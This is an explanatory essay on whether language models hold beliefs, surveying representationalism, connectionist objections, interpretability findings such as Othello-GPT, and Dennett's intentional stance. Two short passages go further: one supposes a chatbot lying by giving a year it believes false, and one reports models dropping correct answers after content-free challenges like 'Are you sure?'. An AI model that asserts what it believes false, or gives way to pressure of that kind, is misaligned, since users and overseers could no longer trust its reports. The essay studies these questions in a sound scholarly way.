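# Whether AI systems have propositional beliefs, and what their inconsistencies show

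## What belief means and how a language model produces an answer

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people routinely describe them as thinking or believing things. Whether such descriptions are ever literally true is a question in the philosophy of mind, and it is harder to answer when a model's answers conflict. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether a certain small railway bridge opened before 1900, and the chatbot might answer yes, in 1894. If the user then asks in a new conversation whether the same bridge opened in the twentieth century, the chatbot might answer yes, in 1907, even though the program has not changed. It is then unclear which year, if either, the chatbot believes.

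The bridge is made up, but researchers see the pattern often enough to build tests around it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers a factual question correctly and then fails on a paraphrase with the same meaning. The paper suggests that the model may well have the fact but not give it reliably, though it is hard to find out directly whether a model "knows" something. Some of the failures may occur because models memorise public test questions and fail on any other wording. Memorisation can't explain all of them, because *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many cases where a model fails on the original wording and succeeds on the paraphrase.

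### Propositions, beliefs and assertions

The two answers about the bridge conflict because they express incompatible propositions. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It is true or false, and people can believe it, doubt it or deny it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. For example, a farmer may hope that it will rain while a forecaster believes that it will. Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. The word doesn't imply faith or doubt here, so it applies even to obvious things, such as people's belief that they have heads.

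Most accounts distinguish beliefs from other mental states, such as desires, by what they do. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evidence typically produces beliefs, beliefs guide people towards what they want, and people take them for granted when reasoning. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. If she finds none, she stops believing that but still wants a beer. A machine might have states that do some of these things but not others, which is one reason there is no quick answer to whether machines have beliefs.

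A paraphrase test assumes that both wordings express the same proposition. That is usually fair, but philosophers disagree about when two sentences express the same proposition. On one view, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Since "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, they are the same proposition, and a child who believes the first also believes the second. Most philosophers find that absurd and count the two as different propositions. If they are right, a model that solves a mathematical problem in one formulation and fails on an equivalent one need not have contradicted itself, because it may only have failed to connect two propositions that are true in the same possible worlds.

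Belief also differs from assertion. An assertion is the act of putting something forward as true, and belief is the state that normally lies behind it when the speaker is sincere. A liar asserts something without believing it. People can also keep their beliefs to themselves, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a Muscovite who in 1937 believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but says nothing. So an assertion is good evidence of belief only in conditions that favour sincerity, and with people we usually have a fair idea of when those conditions hold. When a chatbot produces the sentence "The bridge opened in 1894", the sentence has the form of an assertion, but it is disputed whether any belief lies behind it.

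Beliefs also seem to come in degrees. A full belief is all or nothing, while a credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A standard way to measure credence uses bets. If someone thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as shut, their credence *p* that it is open satisfies *p* = 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.75. They should then pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is shut. Full belief may not be just high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet believe outright, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Philosophers still disagree about whether belief and credence are one attitude or two.

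Decision theorists tend to use "belief" in an even weaker sense, for whatever probability distribution an agent reports. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica on a statistics blog, a speaker who studies medical decisions by language models calls the models' reported probabilities "beliefs". The audience objects to the word and to each substitute, until the speaker is left with "pseudo-probability vectors". A researcher can measure the reported numbers without taking any view on whether the model has a mind, but listeners will still take the word "belief" to mean that it does.

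Finally, people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Eve believes that birds are cute, even while she is doing her taxes and not thinking about birds. It is then a standing belief, and it becomes occurrent when she thinks of it, as she might while watching a sparrow.

### Beliefs nobody has ever rehearsed

A natural way to picture standing beliefs is as items stored in memory. On this picture, Eve's memory holds an item with the content that birds are cute, and she retrieves it when she needs it. Such an item would be an explicit representation, meaning a particular state or structure in a system that has a given content and that the system can use. A spreadsheet cell that holds the number 4 is a simple example.

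The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged this picture in 1977 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) retells. Most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, and a million similar things, without ever having considered them, so it is unclear when they would have stored these beliefs. Similarly, someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end, and no one's head has room for an endless list.

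The usual reply distinguishes explicit from implicit belief. A person explicitly stores the belief that there are eight planets, and implicitly believes whatever follows quickly from what they have stored. But quickness is a matter of degree. People see immediately that eight is less than eleven, but most adults need half a minute and perhaps a pencil to find that 17 × 24 = 408, and it would be odd to say they believed it all along. The limit of implicit belief lies somewhere between these two cases, and the usual reply does not specify where.

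Language models make this philosophical puzzle a practical one. A chatbot will answer a question about zebras and overcoats sensibly, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model already stored that content or constructed it when asked.

### From question to answer

A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple units arranged in layers, with connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which in ordinary use stay fixed and are the same for every user, while the activations differ for each input text.

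A model's weights and activations correspond only loosely, at best, to a person's standing and occurrent beliefs. Training spreads what a model learns over a great many weights, while a fact that the user typed five minutes ago is in the context window rather than the weights. The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time, which normally includes the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer. The model has no other record of the conversation. An instance of the model is the weights together with one particular text in the context window. The bridge story therefore involves two instances with the same weights and different texts, and neither had access to the other's answer. One could describe this as one believer contradicting itself or as two believers who disagree.

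The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which a model might give "be" the highest probability. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one.

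Sampling can produce contradictory answers even when the wording, the weights and the probabilities are all the same. If each year is one token, and after "The bridge opened in" the model gives 0.6 to "1894", 0.3 to "1907" and 0.1 to other years, then of ten users who ask the identical question, about six should get 1894 and three should get 1907. Rewording the question adds a second source of variation, because different input tokens produce different activations, which shift the probabilities.

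The 0.6 is the probability that a certain token comes next. It looks like the model's credence that the bridge opened in 1894, but the two can differ. If the user had first asked for a false sentence about the bridge, a capable model should give "1894" a low probability because the year is right.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, often trillions of words. Millière and Buckner describe the result as a capable "completion engine" that can't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material. They first use examples of prompts with good responses, and then human rankings of the model's own responses, which push it towards answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The most advanced models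 also learn to write out long reasoning before they answer. This brings back the difficulty about quickness, because if a model needs several pages of working to reach a conclusion, it is hard to say whether it already had the belief or only the means of reaching it.

An agent is a language model connected to tools through software. The model outputs a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The software carries it out and puts the result into the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent therefore makes choices as well as statements, and an observer can compare the two.

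### Four kinds of inconsistency

People call models inconsistent on quite different grounds, and the differences affect what one can conclude about belief.

- Contradictory answers: the bridge opened in 1894 according to one answer and in 1907 according to another.
- Probabilities that do not add up: a model puts the chance that the bridge opened before 1900 at 70%, and the chance that it opened in 1900 or later at 50%.
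- Answers that change under pressure: a model answers 1894, the user types "Are you sure?", and the answer becomes 1907.
- Words that do not match choices: an agent writes that a weather service is unreliable, then plans an outdoor wedding around its forecast.

Contradictory answers are a problem for ascribing full beliefs to a model. A model that never flatly contradicts itself can still have probabilities that do not add up, which is a problem for ascribing credences to it. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation should sum to 1, but in the example they sum to 1.2. As the speaker in Jessica's dialogue protests, the probabilities that people report often break the rules of probability too. If breaking those rules were enough to show that there are no credences, many people would not have credences either.

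Changing an answer under pressure can be reasonable. Someone who hears "You are wrong" from a person who might know better has some reason to reconsider, and they never hold both views at once. A change is suspicious when it follows a message that contains no information about the subject. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to look for such changes. The researchers followed a question with "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". In a further experiment, they added a rewording of the question to each challenge and repeated this five times. That experiment used questions from two standard test sets and two models that newer ones have since replaced, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Because a changed answer there could come from either the challenge or the new wording, the plain challenges are a better test of pressure.

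People have long said one thing and done another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) asks what a person believes if they sincerely endorse a proposition whenever it comes up, but their decisions, automatic reactions and offhand remarks all suggest the opposite. There is no agreed answer, so a similar mismatch in an agent can't by itself show that the agent lacks beliefs, though it does mean that nobody should infer those beliefs from the agent's statements alone.

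### Why it matters, and the four positions

Much of the practical interest in whether models have beliefs comes from concern about lying. On the usual definition, a lie is an assertion that the speaker believes is false and makes to get someone else to believe it. Deception, in the ordinary sense, also involves leading someone to accept what one does not believe. Suppose a bridge opened in 1894 and a chatbot answers 1907. If the model believes the year was 1907, it has made a mistake. If it believes the year was 1894, it may have lied. If it has no beliefs, it has produced false text, but has neither lied nor made a mistake. A developer would want to know which of these happened, since better information would fix a mistake but not a lie. Fine-tuning for honesty raises the same question, because honesty in a person means saying what one believes, and people who rank a model's answers can't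 see whether the model believes them.

There are four competing positions on what would settle whether a language model has beliefs. Representationalism is the view that believing a proposition means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. Interpretationism, which Dennett did most to develop, is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as that of a rational agent. Dispositionalism is the view that believing a proposition means being disposed to act and react as a believer of it would. The fourth position is that language models have no beliefs, and that talk of their beliefs is a category error or, at best, a useful fiction.

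## The view that beliefs are stored representations

Representationalism is the closest of the four positions to the everyday picture of beliefs as items in memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, most philosophers of mind today probably largely accept that picture. The best-known version comes from Jerry Fodor, who argued in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought* that people think in an inner language, called Mentalese. In his view, to believe something is to stand in a particular relation to a sentence of Mentalese.

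### The belief box

Mentalese resembles English in that its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on what its words mean and how they fit together. Unlike English it has no sounds, and Fodor thought that all humans are born with the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives his account of belief as a definition, which in slightly simpler notation is:

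X believes that p if and only if X bears relation B to a mental representation that means that p.

On this view, someone who believes that whales are mammals stands in a particular relation to a Mentalese sentence with that meaning. Hoping and intending are different relations to such sentences. A farmer who hopes that it will rain and a forecaster who believes that it will can therefore have the same Mentalese sentence in their minds and differ only in how they are related to it.

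Whether Sydney stands in relation B to a sentence depends on what the sentence does in her thinking. When she goes to the fridge for a beer, the sentence is available to her as a premise and, together with her desire, leads her there. Fodor left the details to psychology, and philosophers use the phrase "belief box" as a placeholder for them. Saying that a sentence is in Sydney's belief box means only that it plays this role. The box contains a token of the sentence, meaning one particular occurrence of it, not the kind of token that language models process.

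Fodor also held that thinking is computation. Someone who believes that whales are mammals, and then learns that Moby Dick is a whale, will usually conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. On Fodor's account, tokens of the two premises cause a token of the conclusion by a mechanical rule that responds only to the form of the sentences, much as a computer can rearrange symbols without access to what they mean. Good rules lead from true sentences to other true sentences, and this gave Fodor an explanation of how a physical object could reason. Critics worry that the account leaves meaning no role in explaining behavior. If a man intends to walk to the grocery store, the fact that his intention is about the grocery store and not the post office ought to help explain where he goes, yet on this account the form of the sentence seems to be enough to explain it. Fodor tried hard to answer the worry,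 but most philosophers who have looked at his answer find it unsatisfactory.

### Why think there are sentences in the head?

One argument for this view is that beliefs seem to cause what people do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it. Several days later, Kai is watching a video about molluscs with a young daughter, remembers the fact and tells her. Something must have preserved the information in the meantime, and a stored representation would do that.

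Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give a sharper example, although they go on to challenge the view. Alice wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he is at the office. When she goes there, she could be acting on the first belief and desire, the second, or both. Most people would say there is a fact about which it was, even if nobody can find it out. That makes sense if the beliefs are separate items, because one could be active while the other is inactive.

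Another argument appeals to productivity, the fact that people can think indefinitely many thoughts. Hardly anyone has considered whether elephants despise bowling, or whether 245 + 382 = 627, but anyone who knows the words can immediately consider either. A finite stock of Mentalese words, with rules for combining them, would explain how a finite brain manages this. A sceptic can object that nobody thinks infinitely many thoughts, so the infinite ability may be just a convenient idealisation that doesn't need explaining.

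The argument from systematicity avoids that objection. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if thoughts are made of parts, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Being able to think about John and Mary doesn't make someone able to think that whales are mammals, because that thought has other parts. Reasoning is systematic too. People who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet" can make the same inference with any other pair of claims, which we should expect if a single operation removes half of any "and" sentence.

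These arguments support representations with parts, but the parts don't have to be words. Some philosophers think that beliefs are more like maps. Maps are systematic too, since a mapping system that can represent the river as north of the mountain can usually represent the mountain as north of the river. Moving a mountain on a map also immediately changes its distance from every town, whereas someone who changes the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" has to work out the consequences separately.

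Sentences can store contradictions more easily than maps can. A single map can't easily show a bridge both crossing and not crossing a river, but a belief box could hold "The bridge opened in 1894" and "The bridge opened in 1907" for years, as long as the system never retrieved both together. So on Fodor's version of representationalism, a system that gives contradictory answers might well have beliefs and have stored two that conflict.

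### Too many beliefs to store

The main objection to the belief box, illustrated earlier with the example of zebras and overcoats, is that people seem to have far more beliefs than they could have stored. Fodor replied by restricting his theory to what he called core cases. He accepted that people have the other beliefs in the everyday sense, but regarded them as idle because they have never played any part in reasoning or decisions. He thought that once such a belief does play a part, there must be a token of the sentence. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", where "intentional" means having content, not being deliberate.

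Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, explains the restriction through Fodor's comparison with water. People used to call all sorts of liquids "water". Chemists found that H₂O was responsible for the useful properties, such as quenching thirst, and the impure liquids now count as water only in a derivative sense. Similarly, psychology might find that stored representations are responsible for the effects of belief, and that everything else people call belief derives from them. Fodor took a related view of rules, requiring a stored rule only where the system consults one. A chess program may follow a rule, such as getting its queen out early, without storing it.

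The reply is consistent, but it narrows the theory so that it no longer covers everything people ordinarily call a belief. The theory also needs a way to tell core beliefs from derived ones, and Schwitzgebel thinks there isn't one. His example is the belief that there are fewer than 2,342,609 beers in the fridge, which a representationalist would say people derive from some core belief about the fridge. Schwitzgebel objects, in a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, that the distinction "has no practical importance" and no empirical support, and that it doesn't match how people ordinarily attribute beliefs.

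In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel takes the point further with what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, and so on. If her beliefs about the beer can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, she has a billion (10⁹) of them. On a strict representationalist view, some exact number of these representations, perhaps one, 37, or 814,406, became active just before she stood up. Schwitzgebel thinks it is silly to ask how many. If someone says she went because there was beer in the fridge, no brain scan could prove them wrong by showing that the active belief was really about Lucky Lager in the door.

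A representationalist could reply that Cynthia has one rich representation of the fridge, perhaps a sort of map, and that all these sentences describe it with varying precision. Schwitzgebel answers that more follows from a rich representation than Cynthia believes. If the representation contains a triangle, it follows that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but Cynthia may know no geometry and not believe this.

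The complaint seems right about beliefs that differ only in detail, but it is less convincing about Alice. Her two reasons for going to the office have different subject matter, and it is natural to ask which one she acted on. So a more modest representationalism could survive. It would hold that people have stored structures that cause what they do, but that English sentences describe those structures only roughly and there is no exact number of them. Other representationalists have attacked the rival view, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do in *Against dispositionalism*.

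### Sixteen propositions in the same weights

Fodor's picture suits a conventional computer, which stores each sentence of a document at particular addresses in its memory. Whether it suits a neural network is much less clear. Chandler notes that theorists have generally wanted a definition of explicit representation that excludes a network's weights. They feel that any information in the weights can't be assessed as true or false, or serve as a premise in further reasoning.

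People ordinarily explain each other's behaviour through beliefs and desires, a practice that philosophers call folk psychology. Ramsey and colleagues argue that explaining behaviour this way presupposes "propositional modularity", meaning that beliefs are discrete, have interpretable contents and act individually as causes. Beliefs are discrete if someone can gain or lose one without the rest changing. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. To see how beliefs could act individually as causes, suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both to reach that conclusion, and on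 the folk-psychological view there is a fact about which he used.

They then built a network that seems to have no such separate beliefs. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They wrote each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal followed by eight for the property. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111, and "Cats have fur" was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave correct outputs for two propositions it had not been trained on, the true "Cats have legs" and the false "Cats have scales".

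If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, a network of this size has 68 connections (16 × 4 + 4), and the same connections are used to encode all sixteen propositions. No part of the network represents the proposition that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network used that piece of information on a particular occasion, because every answer draws on many weights and each weight helps encode many propositions.

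To make the point more vivid, they trained another network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Older computer models of memory kept each proposition in its own labelled node, so adding one meant adding a node and leaving the rest unchanged. The weights of these two networks, however, differed throughout, and no particular difference was the added belief. The two sets of weights also had nothing in common that could count as the belief that dogs have fur. Yet folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as having something in common that explains what they do.

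Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory stores its information all together, people have no beliefs, because nothing in them is even roughly what folk psychology describes. They compare beliefs to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They take no position on whether human memory does work this way. For language models, the argument needs only the premises that folk psychology requires separate beliefs and that language models store their information all together. Nobody has to show that a network is a good model of human memory.

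### Replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon

Some early critics said that such networks were toys that could learn twenty propositions but never a few hundred thousand. Language models show that larger networks do not have this limit. Critics also pointed out that if someone tells Henry where the keys are, he will remember, whereas a network would need retraining. That was a fair point about the small network, but a language model can use a fact from its context window without changing its weights.

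The philosopher William Lycan had a more general reply to arguments of this kind. If the common-sense view of belief proved wrong in many ways, he was willing to conclude that beliefs are rather different from what we thought, instead of that there are none. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, and the planets exist. Ramsey and colleagues respond that by this standard we should also say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. They admit that no general rule distinguishes these cases and that we have to use judgement. Schwitzgebel's complaint about Cynthia's beer helps the defender of belief here. If people never seriously supposed that there was an exact set of active beliefs, a system that lacks one is not so far from the ordinary idea.

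Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a different response, that a network might be the hardware on which a language of thought runs. If so, describing the network's weights would not rule out Mentalese sentences, just as describing a computer's transistors does not rule out its running a word processor. Ramsey and colleagues had set this possibility aside by restricting their argument to networks meant as rivals to language-of-thought theories. Whether a language model implements a language of thought can't be settled by stipulation, so one has to examine its internal workings.

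Other replies identify beliefs with something in the small network itself. One proposal is that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation that "Dogs have fur" produces in the four hidden units. But most beliefs are standing beliefs, which people hold even when they aren't thinking about them, while an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input, and a network has only one pattern at a time. Another proposal is that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions are not separate in the right way. The weights that give the network one disposition also give it the others, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another is inactive, as Clouseau's beliefs can be.

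The most important objection is that the network may store its propositions separately in some way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, and someone looking at the addresses might not be able to tell where the sentence is. But someone who understood the system could erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues agree that finding such storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they saw no reason to expect this, and put the burden of proof on their critics.

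### Looking for separate facts

Researchers now have methods for looking inside neural networks. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) uses results from these methods to argue that language models represent the world according to each of the main philosophical theories of representation.

According to informational theories, a representation must carry information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that p only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of p given that state is 1. Other versions require only that the state make p more probable. Researchers test for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations.

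Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Li and colleagues were still able to train probes that classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

A probe might identify the board accurately even if the model never used a representation of it. The probe could pick up the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board itself. Fodor's condition that representations must cause behaviour rules out such cases, and it can be tested by changing the activations. In the Othello experiment, the researchers changed them to encode a different state for a square, and the model's predictions of the next move changed to suit the altered board.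 A similar test works with grammar. After "I ate these", a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If changing the activation for "these" from plural to singular reverses that, the model was using the information about number.

In Othello-GPT, one activation pattern encodes the whole board, and researchers can read and change its squares separately. A single pattern can therefore have many parts, each with its own content and effects. This casts doubt on Ramsey and colleagues' argument that activation patterns can't be beliefs because a network has only one pattern at a time, while people have many beliefs at once. But the parts of the pattern last only while the model processes a particular game, so they are more like a player's current view of the board than like Henry's memory of where the keys are.

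Lasting memories have to be sought among the facts that a model learned in training, and the evidence about these is more suggestive than decisive. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Meng and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, which measures how much particular components of a model affect its output, and such causal methods have located representations of factual associations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, gets from a question to an answer, including steps that combine separately stored facts. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for instance, a system could combine the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. If researchers can trace which facts contributed to an answer, then a counterpart of the question about Clouseau makes sense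 for a language model, which Ramsey and colleagues denied for their small network.

Locating a fact does not show that it is discrete. A stricter test, taken from the word processor example, is to change one fact and see what else changes. Suppose a researcher edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the fact is discrete, the model should also give the new answer when the question is reworded, and its answers about the Colosseum should not change. If the edit also affects unrelated landmarks, the weights encode the facts jointly, as in Ramsey and colleagues' network. If it changes only the answer to one wording of the question, the researcher has altered a verbal habit. A belief should also be available for reasoning, so it matters whether the edited model gives directions to the tower from a Roman railway station. Even an edit that passed all these tests wouldn't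 show that the fact had been stored where the edit was made, since the edited stage of processing might overwrite what an earlier stage supplies.

Some evidence suggests that models store something smaller than a proposition. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model handles "A is B" correctly but fails on "B is A". For example, a model might complete "The designer of the bridge was" with the right name, but be unable to say what that person designed. If it had stored the proposition itself, it should be able to use it to answer either question. The failures on paraphrases described earlier also suggest that models don't store whole propositions. People sometimes fail to recall things in one direction too, so such failures don't rule out stored propositions, but explaining them that way requires a further assumption about faulty retrieval.

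Work on language models has weakened Ramsey and colleagues' argument without vindicating Fodor. It is no longer plausible that a network's information must form an indivisible whole, so that questions about particular contents make no sense. But a part that researchers can find and change may still fall short of being a sentence in a belief box.

### Maps, toads and training

The other theories that Goldstein and Levinstein consider don't require sentences. Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick tested this with GPT-3, an early model that had learned only from text. They gave it grids of zeros with a single 1, and examples of how to describe the 1's position. After examples that used only northerly and easterly directions, the model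 could also label southerly and westerly ones. It could still do so when the researchers rotated the grids, which makes it less likely that it was repeating descriptions from its training text. They got similar results with colours, where the numerical codes for reds helped the model find those for blues. But structure alone can't determine what a representation is about, because different sets of things can have the same pattern of relations.

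On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents also depends on its function. A toad has perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because those states helped its ancestors catch flies, and this history makes the states represent such objects. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a language model a comparable history, since it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors. Mutations are random, while training adjusts weights in the direction of fewer errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, since in both cases a state is there because of what it does. A critic might still question what function the model's states have. Training rewards good predictions of text, and a state could improve those predictions without having the function of tracking anything outside the text.

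Fodor also required that representations produce behaviour in roughly the way that ordinary reasoning would. The evidence for this is more mixed. Nanda and colleagues found that a small model trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, first memorised examples, then switched to a general method that amounts to adding positions around a circle. By contrast, other researchers found signs that Othello-GPT picks its moves using thousands of narrow rules in addition to a model of the board. Vafa and colleagues looked for the same kind of internal model in games, logic puzzles and navigation tasks, and found that its coherence varied. Some systems did well on the usual tests without a coherent internal model.

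Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but that it is still open whether they have beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide action. They allow that some of their conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet a few of them. Their claim about representations concerns activations, not weights, so these representations could be the counterparts of occurrent beliefs. For standing beliefs, a representationalist still needs an account of what the weights contain.

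## Dennett's view that a believer is whatever can be predicted as a rational agent

A representationalist has to look inside a system to find out what it believes. But people were good at telling what others believe long before anyone knew much about brains. Dennett based his account of belief on the method they use. In his view, a believer is anything whose behaviour that method predicts well enough.

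### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explains the method with the example of someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance, which means working out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but she would have to track far too many parts. People mostly use the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

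She could instead take the design stance, and rely on what the machine's makers designed it to do. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the move, provided nothing breaks down. People predict alarm clocks this way, by looking at the time on the dial, and don't need to know whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict like this. The player's best hope was to assume that the program was good at chess, and to work out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it had. This is the intentional stance. The information might include facts about the player herself, such as that she can't see four moves ahead. The prediction will fail if the program has a weakness she doesn't know about, but it is still useful. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers*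 that a typical position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. The player can therefore rule out most moves even when she can't predict exactly which one the program will make.

Dennett calls anything people can predict in this way an intentional system. In 1971 he claimed only that treating the chess computer as if it had beliefs works, not that it really has them, and he was happy for others to call what it has "belief-analogues". Ten years later he went further, writing that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense of the word.

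The strategy often succeeds where a description of bodily movements would fail. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If someone moved the bar an inch farther away, a mouse that had learned only a sequence of movements would jab its nose into empty air. We expect the mouse to take a fifth step, because we suppose it wants food and believes that pressing the bar will bring food.

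Dennett thought that such predictions take intelligence for granted and so do not explain it. He compared them to a loan. A scientist who describes one part of the brain as sending a message to another assumes that the second part can understand messages, and has to repay the loan later by explaining how that part works in terms of its design. So it may be true, and useful to know, that a chess program wants to protect its rook, but this does not explain how the program does it.

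### Which beliefs to assign

The method in *True Believers* is to treat a system as a rational agent and work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

To work out what a system believes, Dennett suggests starting with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will believe that it has a door, but probably has no view about the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For instance, a man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on a bar stool may rightly believe that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The starting list of desires includes survival,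 food, comfort and the avoidance of pain, along with whatever the system believes is a means to these.

An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together. If a man is standing under a tree, that is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. We could ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell us the truth. Dennett thinks we avoid this circularity by assuming that, in general, people have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances.

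More basically, Dennett argues that assigning beliefs to a system gives us no predictive power unless we also assume that it is rational, in that it believes what follows from them. Suppose a mouse can see a cat at the left hole and cheese at the right. We predict that it will go for the cheese because we assume both that it believes there is a cat on the left and that it concludes it had better not go left. If it might fail to draw that conclusion, it might do anything at all. Dennett expects the assumption to hold for animals because natural selection has favoured those that respond appropriately to their surroundings, and for a chess computer because its programmers designed it to respond appropriately.

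Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that a person is ideally rational, believing everything that follows from their beliefs and never believing a contradiction. Since nobody is perfectly rational, the interpreter then makes allowances as the evidence requires. The interpreter considers only the consequences that bear on what the person is about to do, so the person need not store an endless list of them. This also solves the belief box's problem with zebras and overcoats. A person can believe that zebras don't wear overcoats without having stored anything to that effect, as long as the belief is part of the best interpretation of their behavior.

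### Patterns in noise

If belief depends on a strategy for prediction, whether someone has beliefs can seem to depend on who is predicting them. Dennett discusses a version of this worry that he owes to the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles. They don't need the intentional stance, so it might seem that from their point of view people are not believers.

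Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Suppose they predict the exact finger movements and vocal cord vibrations with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The pattern is what all these movements have in common, and the Martians would not see it.

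In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett illustrated the idea with pictures of a row of evenly spaced black squares, made of dots and overlaid with different amounts of random noise. The squares are obvious when there is a little noise, but with enough of it nobody could find them. On his account, there is a real pattern in the dots if some description of them is shorter than a list of them all. Suppose a picture has 900 dots, each black or white, so that the list takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can state the rule for the squares and then give the positions of the nine exceptions. Each position takes ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the whole description is much shorter than the list. But if each dot has an even chance of being the wrong colour, the rule doesn't shorten the description, and we may as well list the dots.

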